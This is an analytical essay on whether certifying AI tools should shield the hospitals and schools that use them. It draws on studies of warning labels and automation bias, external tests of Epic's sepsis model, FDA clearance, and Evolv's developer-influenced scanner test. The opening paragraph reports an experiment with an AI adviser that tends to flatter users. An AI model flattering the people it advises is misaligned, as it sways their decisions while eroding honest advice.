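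The wording of the certifier's statement matters a great deal. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people took advice from an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that they were dealing with an AI, and others saw a warning about flattery, with or without a description of its effects. Both warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the system, including how objective and trustworthy it seemed, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

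*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a review of existing studies. The review concerns AI advisers that an organisation offers under its own name, such as a bank's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant, although most of its evidence comes from other settings. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who did not. People caught more errors when researchers told them where a system tended to fail. A certificate that states "not tested on patients under 18" would probably do more good than one that states that no test is perfect, and it would give a court a much clearer warning to point to.

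Even a clear warning might not protect the organisation that gives it. Blanchard and colleagues mention a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible.

### Trust is a poor guide to reliance

Most of these studies asked people what they thought, but people often act differently from what they say. Psychologists call overreliance on a machine's output *automation bias*, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The radiologist who overlooked the twelve-year-old's nodule after the software marked nothing made an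 error of omission.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both trust and behaviour. They gave 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 fictional patients each, along with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The recommendation was deliberately wrong for 11 of the patients. The clinicians accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. They rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, so they had noticed a difference, but a survey of their trust alone would have made them look more careful than they were.

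The 50% figure should not be applied to a working hospital. The researchers recruited clinicians through an online panel without checking their credentials, no real patient was at risk, and the AI was wrong more than half the time, which is much worse than anything a hospital would knowingly buy. The AI also had no certificate. But the experiment does show that people can doubt a recommendation and still follow it, so a certificate might affect reliance without affecting trust, or the reverse.

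Feedback greatly changes how people treat an unreliable system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI assistant. The good version of the assistant always argued for the right answer, and the bad version always argued for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the good assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, people had no reliable way to tell the two apart, and the bad assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the good one 38%.

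This matters for certificates because many deployers don't get prompt feedback. A radiologist may not learn for months that a scan marked clear contained a nodule, and may never learn it if the patient goes to another hospital. A certificate could have the most influence in such cases, because deployers have little experience to check it against. But neither experiment resembles radiologists' daily work with cleared software, and both involved systems that were wrong far more often than a product on the market should be.

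*Certified But Imperfect*, which Wischnewski and three co-authors presented in April 2026, reports an online study that measured reliance on AI systems with and without a certificate. The 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the paper, gives the average trust before use as 3.53 for certified systems and 3.19 for uncertified ones. Vigilance, or how closely people meant to watch the system, was 3.67 with a certificate and 3.87 without. After people used the system, these differences faded and its actual reliability mattered most. When a system performed badly, people were more disappointed if it was certified.

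The certificate's one good effect on behaviour, according to OwnYourAI, was that people who used an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often when it carried a certificate. But good reliance also means rejecting wrong advice, and the vendor doesn't report whether the certificate affected that. If the effect on vigilance is real, it matters most at purchase, when an organisation has no experience with the product and must decide whether to pay for local validation.

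### Do better systems get the certificates?

Less checking does little harm if certified products are better, but they may not be if buyers can't judge quality for themselves and certificates are easy to get. A well-known company then gains little from a certificate because buyers already trust it, while a company with something to hide gains a lot. The applicants a certifier should least want are therefore the keenest to apply, which economists call *adverse selection*. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) argues that AI has the features that make such a market likely, since a system can look highly accurate to its users and still have hidden defects.

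In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found adverse selection among websites that held a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that sold such certification. He checked the sites against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as harmful downloads and spam. By this measure, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about 2.5% of all the sites tested.

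This can happen even if the certifier turns some bad applicants away. Suppose bad sites apply for a seal *a* times as often as good ones, and the certifier rejects a share *r* of the bad applicants and none of the good. The odds that a certified site is bad are then *a*(1 − *r*) times the odds for sites in general. In Edelman's figures this multiple is about 2.2. If TRUSTe rejected half of all bad applicants, bad sites must have applied about 4.5 times as often as good ones. A seal makes a site more likely to be good only when *a*(1 − *r*) is below 1, that is, when the certifier rejects enough bad applicants to offset their higher rate of applying.

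TRUSTe could fairly object that it certified privacy policies, and that a site can keep its privacy promises and still send a lot of spam. But that distinction would not have helped a shopper who took the seal as a general sign of honesty, as the accountants' seal had led consumers to do. Edelman also found that sites with a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a stricter rival and an arm of the Better Business Bureau, were slightly more trustworthy than average. The problem was therefore less certification itself than how little some certifiers checked.

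### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make certifiers more truthful comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported unfavorable results risked losing the client. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants.

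For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers returned to some plants soon after the audit to repeat the auditor's measurements (back-checks). In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their reports. The other plants kept the old system, but engineers took measurements there too, so the researchers could check the accuracy of both groups of auditors.

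Under the old system, the audits were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and even if all 7 that failed were over the limit, so were 52 of those that passed, or 56%. Knowing that a plant had passed therefore lowered the probability that it was over the limit by at most three percentage points, from 59% to 56%.

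Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. Honest certification can therefore change the behaviour of those it covers, because a plant manager who can no longer buy a clean report has more reason to spend money on filters.

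The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. It also concerns pollution, which an engineer can measure again on another day, and a regulator that could penalise a plant for a bad result. Retesting an AI system is often easier than remeasuring a plant's emissions, provided the certifier keeps the test cases and the developer allows access. Central payment is harder to copy, because in most AI certification the developer still picks and pays the certifier. The developer's influence over a test was disputed in the case of weapon scanners for American schools.

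These results give some reason to doubt the rule for underwriters, who could rely on WorldCom's audit although WorldCom had paid for it. An accounting firm that audits badly risks its reputation, its professional licence and legal liability, but Gujarat's auditors were licensed too, and many of their reports were still false. To decide whether a deployer's reliance was reasonable, a court could therefore ask who chose the certifier and whether anyone ever repeated its tests, both of which a deployer can find out before it buys.

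### Certified safety management

Other evidence is more favourable to certification, and it concerns the kind of standard that seemed least useful to our hospital. OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required an organisation to set up procedures but did not set a required result, such as a maximum number of injuries. This raises the concern that firms might write the manuals, get the certificate and otherwise carry on as before.

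Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, combined the records of several large certification companies with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. Workplaces that later obtained the certificate already had fewer injuries than similar ones, the reverse of what Edelman found. After certification, their injuries and illnesses fell by about another 20% relative to comparable workplaces without it. The certificate was therefore a sign of a safer workplace.

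This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody assigned certificates at random. A firm may seek certification when it hires a new safety manager, and the manager, rather than the certificate, may be what reduces injuries. Employers also report their own injury figures, and those that value their certificates have some reason to leave out minor cases. Still, the study is a good reason not to dismiss audits of procedures altogether. A certifier's auditors visited these workplaces repeatedly, and the standard required changes in daily routine that were hard to fake for years.

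How far the result applies to AI depends on what causes the harm. Many workplace injuries come from poor routines, such as leaving a machine without a guard or not cleaning up a spill, which a management standard addresses. A management standard for AI could similarly prevent harm from ignored complaints or untested updates, but it would do much less about software that misses children's nodules.

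### Experiments that nobody has run

Studies of labels mostly measure what ordinary people think of a certified system, and studies of auditors measure whether certified organisations behave better. A court deciding whether to excuse a hospital needs to know whether its staff follow wrong output more often because the software carries a certificate. But hardly anyone has measured this in professionals or in whole organisations.

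Two reviews show that research is far from establishing what certificates do. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, examined 140 studies of clinicians and AI. Only 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied on self-reports. Researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people deal with an AI that may be wrong. All but a few measure whether people relied on the AI's answer, but only two examine whether people became sceptical and six whether they checked. The studies varied explanations, sources, warnings and politeness, but none varied whether the system had a certificate.

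Researchers could faireasily run an experiment with clinicians using the fictional patients from Choudhury and colleagues. They could tell half the clinicians that a regulator had cleared the software, then count how often each group accepted its wrong recommendations. Suppose clinicians accept 50% without a certificate, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. If every answer were independent, they would need about 390 wrong recommendations in each group. But answers from the same clinician tend to be similar. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 and 11 wrong recommendations per clinician, they would need about 106 clinicians in each group, roughly three times as many people as Choudhury and colleagues recruited. To test whether clinicians notice when a patient falls outside the tested conditions, the researchers could include some children and tell a third group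 that the clearance covered only adults.

A study of organisations would take more work, because the important decision comes before any clinician sees the software. Tausch and colleagues suggest testing professional buyers, who may understand a certificate better than the public does. Researchers could send purchasing teams the same product file with and without a certificate and record how many ask for a test on their own patients. They could also compare what teams do when the certificate gives legal immunity and when it is only evidence of care. That comparison would test whether immunity makes organisations skip local validation, a claim that so far rests on economic reasoning, not measurement.

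Neither side in a lawsuit can yet rely on a general finding about how certificates affect professionals. Parents who argue that a radiologist became less careful because a regulator had cleared the software will need evidence from that hospital. The viewing software may record how long the radiologist kept each scan open, and a sharp drop in reading times after the hospital installed the detector would be more useful to a court than any of the surveys.

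## Hospitals that use cleared or vendor-tested AI

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs and often kills. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors find early sepsis hard to recognise, so many American hospitals run software that monitors patients' records for signs of it and raises alerts. Hundreds of them use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which also supplies their electronic records. Epic released the model in 2018 and reported its accuracy at three sites. Those figures came from Epic rather than a certifier, and several hospitals have since tested whether the model is as accurate elsewhere.

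### The sepsis model at Michigan and elsewhere

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published the best-known test in 2021. They compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 adult stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of those (12%). It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert could have helped those patients most.

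Researchers usually summarise the performance of such a tool by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

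Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the Michigan team got different results because they defined sepsis differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

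So the definition of a correct answer should also count as one of the tested conditions. A purchasing manager could have found Michigan's patients similar to Epic's and still expected the model to perform far better than it did.

Results elsewhere varied widely. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that it caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected outside tests of several Epic tools. In one network of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUROC ran from 0.54, hardly better than a coin flip, to 0.72. The review also shows how Epic's figures held up in general:

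| What the Epic tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Every outside figure is lower than the developer's, though the difference is very small for the deterioration score. Some of the outside studies covered unusual groups, such as people with advanced cancer, which may explain part of the larger gaps. Because the gaps vary so much, a hospital can't correct for a developer's optimism by subtracting a standard amount from its figures.

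### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. This time the results supported Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site.

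| Health system | AUROC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are right at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

All four hospitals had tuned the model first, so the study doesn't show how it performs untuned. Tuning also means that hospitals run different models under one name, and the same score means different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, largely because few of its patients had sepsis (the base-rate effect). Also, 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases were left out of the test because those patients met the definition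 of sepsis in their first hour, before the hospital had a blood count, and Epic advises against using early scores without one.

The evidence is less settled on whether the new version flags sepsis before doctors suspect it. Wong and Currey's team found only a slight drop in AUROC, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted the model's scores only up to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a larger drop at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

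In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. A hospital still using the old version could argue that it bought the model before anyone had published a thorough outside test. At that point, like a buyer of goods who holds a producer's written assurance, it had no particular reason to doubt Epic. That changed in 2021, when a published test showed the model missing two-thirds of cases. This was a clear warning sign, and the hospital can follow it up because its own records contain both the scores and the outcomes. A hospital that never checked would have a poor answer in court, but one that found the old version worked well on its patients would have a good one, since results differed so much between hospitals.

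### What FDA clearance establishes

A regulator's clearance would have given these hospitals more assurance than a developer's word, but less than many buyers assume. Many sepsis tools have operated as general decision-support software without any FDA review, according to MedCity News (2026). The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), treats software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a medical device, partly because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent alert.

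In April 2026 the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis tool, the first AI system cleared to monitor patients continuously for sepsis. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists the decision as "Substantially Equivalent". Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through this 510(k) route, in which the developer compares its product with a device already legally on sale. The FDA clears the new product if it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. If the technology differs, the developer must also show that the difference doesn't raise new kinds of safety questions.

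Substantial equivalence is a comparison with an existing device, so the decision alone does not tell a hospital how often the new device is right. The route also doesn't require the developer to follow new patients in a trial. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that many AI devices come to market with little or no clinical evaluation. Others are evaluated extensively. Bayesian Health's founder told MedCity News that the company spent years with the FDA agreeing on definitions of sepsis, testing the tool in varied hospitals, and studying missed cases and alert fatigue (staff ignoring alerts because there are too many). Hospitals that bought the first version of Epic's sepsis tool would have benefited from similar work. A poorly tested device can receive the same decision as a well-tested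 one, so a buyer has to read the evidence summary that the FDA publishes with it.

According to the FDA record republished by Innolitics (2026), the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's tool for adults in emergency departments and acute care, and staff should not diagnose sepsis on the basis of its warning alone. The FDA did not authorise a "predetermined change control plan" for the tool, which would let the developer make agreed changes to the software without seeking a new clearance. A hospital that receives a substantially changed version should therefore ask whether the FDA has cleared it. If a developer retrained a cleared model for each hospital, as Epic does with its own model, every hospital would have to ask.

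### Recalls and tests at new sites

Hospitals can follow recalls of cleared devices at almost no cost. Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had 182 recalls in total, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

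Devices with no clinical validation in their FDA summaries had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6–4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, year and medical specialty. That does not prove that testing prevents recalls, since careful companies may both test more and build better products. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early, but the companies may also sell more units, so more people notice the faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. Still, in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 903 devices, Ren and Caiani (2026) also found more recalls where information on clinical studies was missing.

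The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reported Lee and colleagues' findings, so hospital managers can hardly claim they weren't warned. Before signing a contract, a careful buyer should therefore check for a validation study and treat its absence as a warning sign.

The absence of a recall is much less informative. Developers recall products that are faulty, but a detector that does badly on one hospital's children may be working as its label describes. Only tests at new sites can reveal this kind of problem, as the Freiburg test did for Lunit's X-ray tool. Healthcare Brew cites a March 2025 review that found even AI programs with strong evidence before launch "frequently" do worse in varied real-world settings.

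### What the law expects of the hospital

American law lets doctors use a cleared device outside its clearance (*off-label use*). The FDA regulates what companies sell and leaves the practice of medicine largely to doctors and state law. The US Supreme Court accepted off-label use as a normal result of this division in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). So using software cleared only for adults on a child is not malpractice in itself. The parents must show that careful professionals would have acted differently, usually with an expert witness. They can use the label as evidence, though states differ on how much it can prove without an expert.

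The law tolerates off-label use because a doctor may have good reason to think a product will help a particular patient. Much of children's medicine depends on such judgments, since companies often test only on adults. But nobody in our fictional hospital made such a judgment. It would be much easier to defend a radiologist who knew about the adult-only label, read the whole scan first and then used the software as an extra check.

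A hospital also owes patients a duty of care separate from its doctors' duty. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a student's broken leg lost its circulation in a plaster cast, and surgeons later had to amputate. The hospital argued that it only had to do what similar hospitals in the area did. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the verdict against the hospital. The jury could consider national accreditation standards, state licensing rules and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what the hospital should have done, although none of them was conclusive.

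In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits American hospitals, issued similar guidance for hospitals' use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* reports that the guidance includes recommendations on local validation and monitoring. It is voluntary, but under the reasoning in *Darling* the parents' lawyer could show it to a jury as evidence that leading hospital bodies think such checks are desirable and practical.

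In 2026, the Joint Commission introduced an AI certificate for hospitals themselves. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health network to earn one. The certificate covers areas including governance, data management and safety monitoring, but Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that the program does not validate individual tools. It also does not assess whether a tool suits a particular use, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman. A certified hospital can therefore show a jury that it has a sensible process for choosing and monitoring its software. A good process counts in an ordinary negligence case, although a similar argument did not help the shipowners in the *Libra* case because their duty was non-delegable.

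A hospital's policy counts in its favor only if the hospital followed it. If the policy says staff will test each tool on local patients, and they didn't test the nodule detector, the parents can use the policy against the hospital, much as Darling's lawyers used his hospital's bylaws.

A federal discrimination rule, *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), applies even before anyone is injured. It covers "patient care decision support tools", from AI to paper flowcharts, at hospitals and other health organisations that receive federal money. These organisations must make "reasonable efforts" to find the tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools lead to discrimination. Epic's second sepsis model uses the patient's age, according to Dutta and colleagues, so the rule applies to it.

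A nodule detector that analyses only the scan may have no such input, but the rule's general ban on discriminating through a tool still applies to it. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a 2024 summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that a hospital need not obtain the developer's training data. If the hospital knows or should know that a tool could discriminate, though, it should consult the developer or public sources. Under this approach, an adult-only label would be a good reason to ask how the detector performs on children.

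When the health department investigates a complaint, it may consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended and regulators approved, what the developer told the hospital, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. A clearance is therefore one of several factors that can help the hospital, and it helps only if the hospital used the tool for the cleared purpose. The rule addresses only unequal treatment, so a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases in every group would not necessarily break it.

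In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation insofar as they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The department's June 2026 notice of the affected provisions (Federal Register, 2026) does not include the rule on decision tools, which remains in force.

### Hospitals too small to test everything

Smaller hospitals can fairly object that these expectations suit large university systems, which have statisticians and tens of thousands of patients. Rural hospitals often have neither. Even large systems don't always test. Wong and Currey's team notes that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without doing their own validation.

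Even a small hospital can have enough patients to detect a failure as large as Michigan's. The Massachusetts study included two critical access hospitals, a category of small, mostly rural hospitals. They had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, an average of 51 each. Suppose a hospital with 51 cases wants to know whether a tool catches 60% of cases, as the new version can, or only a third, as the old one did at Michigan. If it rejects any tool that catches fewer than 25 of the 51, it will wrongly reject a 60% tool about 4% of the time and correctly reject a one-third tool about 99% of the time. Fifty-one cases are too few to distinguish 60% from 55%, or to show how the tool performs on a small group of patients.

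Cost is a better objection. Somebody has to establish which patients really had sepsis, and much of that work is the same for a small hospital as for a large one, even though the small hospital's test protects fewer patients. Under Hand's formula, a small hospital that would have to pay for a full test alone therefore has a weaker duty to run one. Sharing the work strengthens that duty by lowering each hospital's cost. Ten hospitals that split a $50,000 test, for example, pay $5,000 each. The four health systems in Wong and Currey's study shared the work by using the same definitions and methods, analysing their own patients, and combining the results without sharing patient data. But their alert thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that uses another's results still has to check where to set its own.

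Introducing a tool in stages also helps. Mass General Brigham first ran Epic's new version silently. The software scored patients every 15 minutes, but no clinician saw the scores, so the hospital could count the mistakes before anybody's treatment depended on the software. The best time for a silent run is before a tool goes live. Wong and Currey's team would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts.

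Monitoring after launch can be fairly cheap. A small hospital can count its alerts and the sepsis cases that triggered none each month, and look into any sudden change, such as one after a software update. The head of the Coalition for Health AI told HIT Consultant (2025) that the coalition's guidance should be usable by health systems of all sizes, and Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that critical access hospitals can apply for the certificate.

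There is some evidence that smaller sites rely on software more. *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* (Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues, 2022) surveyed European users of BoneXpert, which estimates a child's bone maturity from a hand X-ray. Its developer, Visiana, designed it to replace the radiologist's estimate. Of 282 radiologists, 97 replied. At sites that used the software on 300 or fewer X-rays a year, 41% let it take over the estimate completely, compared with 25% at busier sites.

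The survey also asked what earned the radiologists' trust:

| Reason for trusting BoneXpert | Radiologists who still rated or checked images | Radiologists who let BoneXpert take over |
|---|---|---|
| Published performance data | 69% | 75% |
| Regulatory approval and quality assurance | 43% | 56% |
| Own department's validation | 20% | 6% |

These figures suggest that local validation does not simply make people comfortable enough to stop checking. It may reveal weaknesses that keep them careful, or careful departments may be more likely to test. The figures don't show how many departments had run a test, since a radiologist could have run one and trusted the software for other reasons. The evidence is also thin, because the last row covers only about 15 people and shows the only significant difference among the seven the researchers tested. Visiana employed two of the four authors, and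 everyone surveyed was a Visiana customer.

BoneXpert does part of the checking itself. It examines each bone separately, discards any that look unlike those it was trained on, and gives no estimate if fewer than eight remain. Almost half the respondents named this refusal as a reason for trusting it. Even a hospital that can't afford a validation study can ask for a similar safeguard when it buys software. Our hospital's nodule detector could simply decline any scan of a patient under 18, because scan files normally contain the patient's date of birth.

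## School weapon scanners and the US SAFETY Act

Unlike a hospital with sepsis software, a school can't test a weapon scanner on its past records, because it has no record of the knives that students carried in unnoticed. Schools therefore depend heavily on other people's tests. The school district in Utica, New York, spent $3.7 million on AI scanners from Evolv Technology, and according to Blad (2023), its leaders regretted the purchase in less than a year.

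### A test that the developer paid for

Evolv's main product, Express, is a pair of pillars that people walk between. Low-frequency electromagnetic fields detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects, according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). (Ferguson sat on the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, the US consumer protection agency.) Software trained on roughly 50,000 scans then classifies the objects, as *AI scanner didn't detect a knife used in school attack* explains. Evolv marketed Express as a way for schools to screen crowds with few staff, because nobody had to stop or empty their pockets. But the operator must choose a sensitivity setting, and a setting that finds more knives also stops more students for their laptops.

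In October 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express scanner in Columbus, Ohio. NCS4 has outside experts watch a product at a real public event and score it against a list of requirements. It gave Express 2.84 out of 3 in a public report in March 2022. Evolv advertised this as validation by a "fully independent third party".

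IPVM, a publication that covers security technology, later obtained the unpublished version, which was much less flattering:

| | Full results | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| Knives | 53% detected overall, and none at all of some knives; score of 1.3 out of 3 | Only an average of 2.7 for eight weapon-detection items |
| Micro-compact pistols | 92% detected, below the requirement | Only the same average |
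| Non-ferrous metals, such as aluminium | Not detected, according to an evaluator's comment in a draft | No mention |
| Laptops, umbrellas and other large items | Not tested; a draft warned that they "will" cause false alarms | They "may" cause false alarms |

The average hid the problem with knives. If the eight items counted equally, the other seven must have averaged 2.9 for the overall score to be 2.7. The overall score also gave an icon for a lost connection as much weight as finding knives. The 53% is an average too, and a student with a kind of knife the scanner never detects can bring it in every day. The testers used one of the highest sensitivity settings, so a school using a lower one should have expected to miss more.

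The documents in IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* show how the public report came about. Evolv paid for the test, as Gujarat's factories paid their auditors, and two people familiar with the costs put the price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons at a list price of $10,000 each. It drafted the scoring criteria and delivered the final version the day before the test. The report then went through at least 14 drafts and lost more than half its pages. A day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 to delete a low score for the scanner's audible alarm, but NCS4 kept it.

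Evolv replied that it had only commented on drafts and had never requested changes to scores, which is hard to reconcile with the marketing chief's email. It also said that publishing the details would give attackers a "blueprint", and that customers could read the private report if they signed a confidentiality agreement. The security argument is a fair reason not to list the knives that get through, but NCS4 could have published the 1.3 score for knives without naming any. NCS4 said that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. It also said that its reports are records of observation, not "a validation of capabilities", which would mean that Evolv had been advertising a kind of certificate that NCS4 did not issue.

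### The stabbing in Utica and the FTC's case

On 31 October 2022, a student at Thomas R. Proctor High School in Utica brought in a large knife that the scanner missed, and stabbed a classmate. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, which the FTC later alleged produced a false alarm rate of 50%. If half the students without weapons set off the scanner, a school of 1,000 has to search about 500 of them every morning, which removes most of the advantage over a metal detector. The district switched to metal detectors at Proctor, but Gizmodo reported that it was apparently still using Evolv's scanners in its 12 other schools, despite this clear warning that they could miss weapons.

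The injured student, Ehni Ler Htoo, sued in November 2023. Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS' new weapons detectors* (2023) reports that he named Evolv, its contractor Day Automation, the school district, and the city, whose police operated the scanners. His lawyers said that Evolv and Day had deceived the district, and that the district had shown a "lack of due diligence" by failing to research the company or consider other products. Both claims can be true, just as WorldCom's underwriters could be victims of a fraud and still be liable for not investigating it.

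The FTC brought its own case against Evolv in November 2024. It alleged that the company had falsely claimed that Express detected all weapons, ignored harmless items and outperformed metal detectors. It also alleged that Evolv had called the tester in the NCS4 report independent without disclosing that the company had helped to design the test, helped to remove bad results and sponsored the luncheons.

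Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, reproduced in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), forbids the company to make claims about its products' performance, or about any testing, without reliable evidence. It also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. They must have signed between April 2022 and June 2023, and the order excludes any school or district that

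- ran a pilot of at least 30 days before buying,
- bought 15 or more units, or
- installed more units over 45 days after the first ones.

The order gives no reason for these exclusions, but the first and third make sense if a buyer who has used a product for a month can no longer blame the seller's marketing. A court could apply the same reasoning to a deployer that asks to be excused. A pilot gives the deployer its own evidence about the product, and it then has to explain what it did with that evidence.

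All five commissioners voted for the case, but they disagreed about letting schools cancel their contracts. The FTC had sued under a provision that allows injunctions against present or future violations, and the Supreme Court held in 2021 that this provision doesn't let the agency recover money. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that releasing schools from future payments rewrites their contracts and amounts to a refund. Ferguson replied that the victim of a misrepresentation may always withdraw from the contract, so a company that keeps enforcing it is still profiting from the deception. Because the order returned no money already paid, Ferguson considered it an injunction, though one "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. At most, the order let the district stop paying for scanners. It didn't compensate any injured student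 or decide whether the district had been careless.

Evolv replied that the FTC had challenged old marketing materials and not the "core efficacy" of its products, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. That description is generous to Evolv, because the complaint alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. Evolv also said it had always encouraged customers to test independently. That may help Evolv, but it makes a district's failure to test harder to defend.

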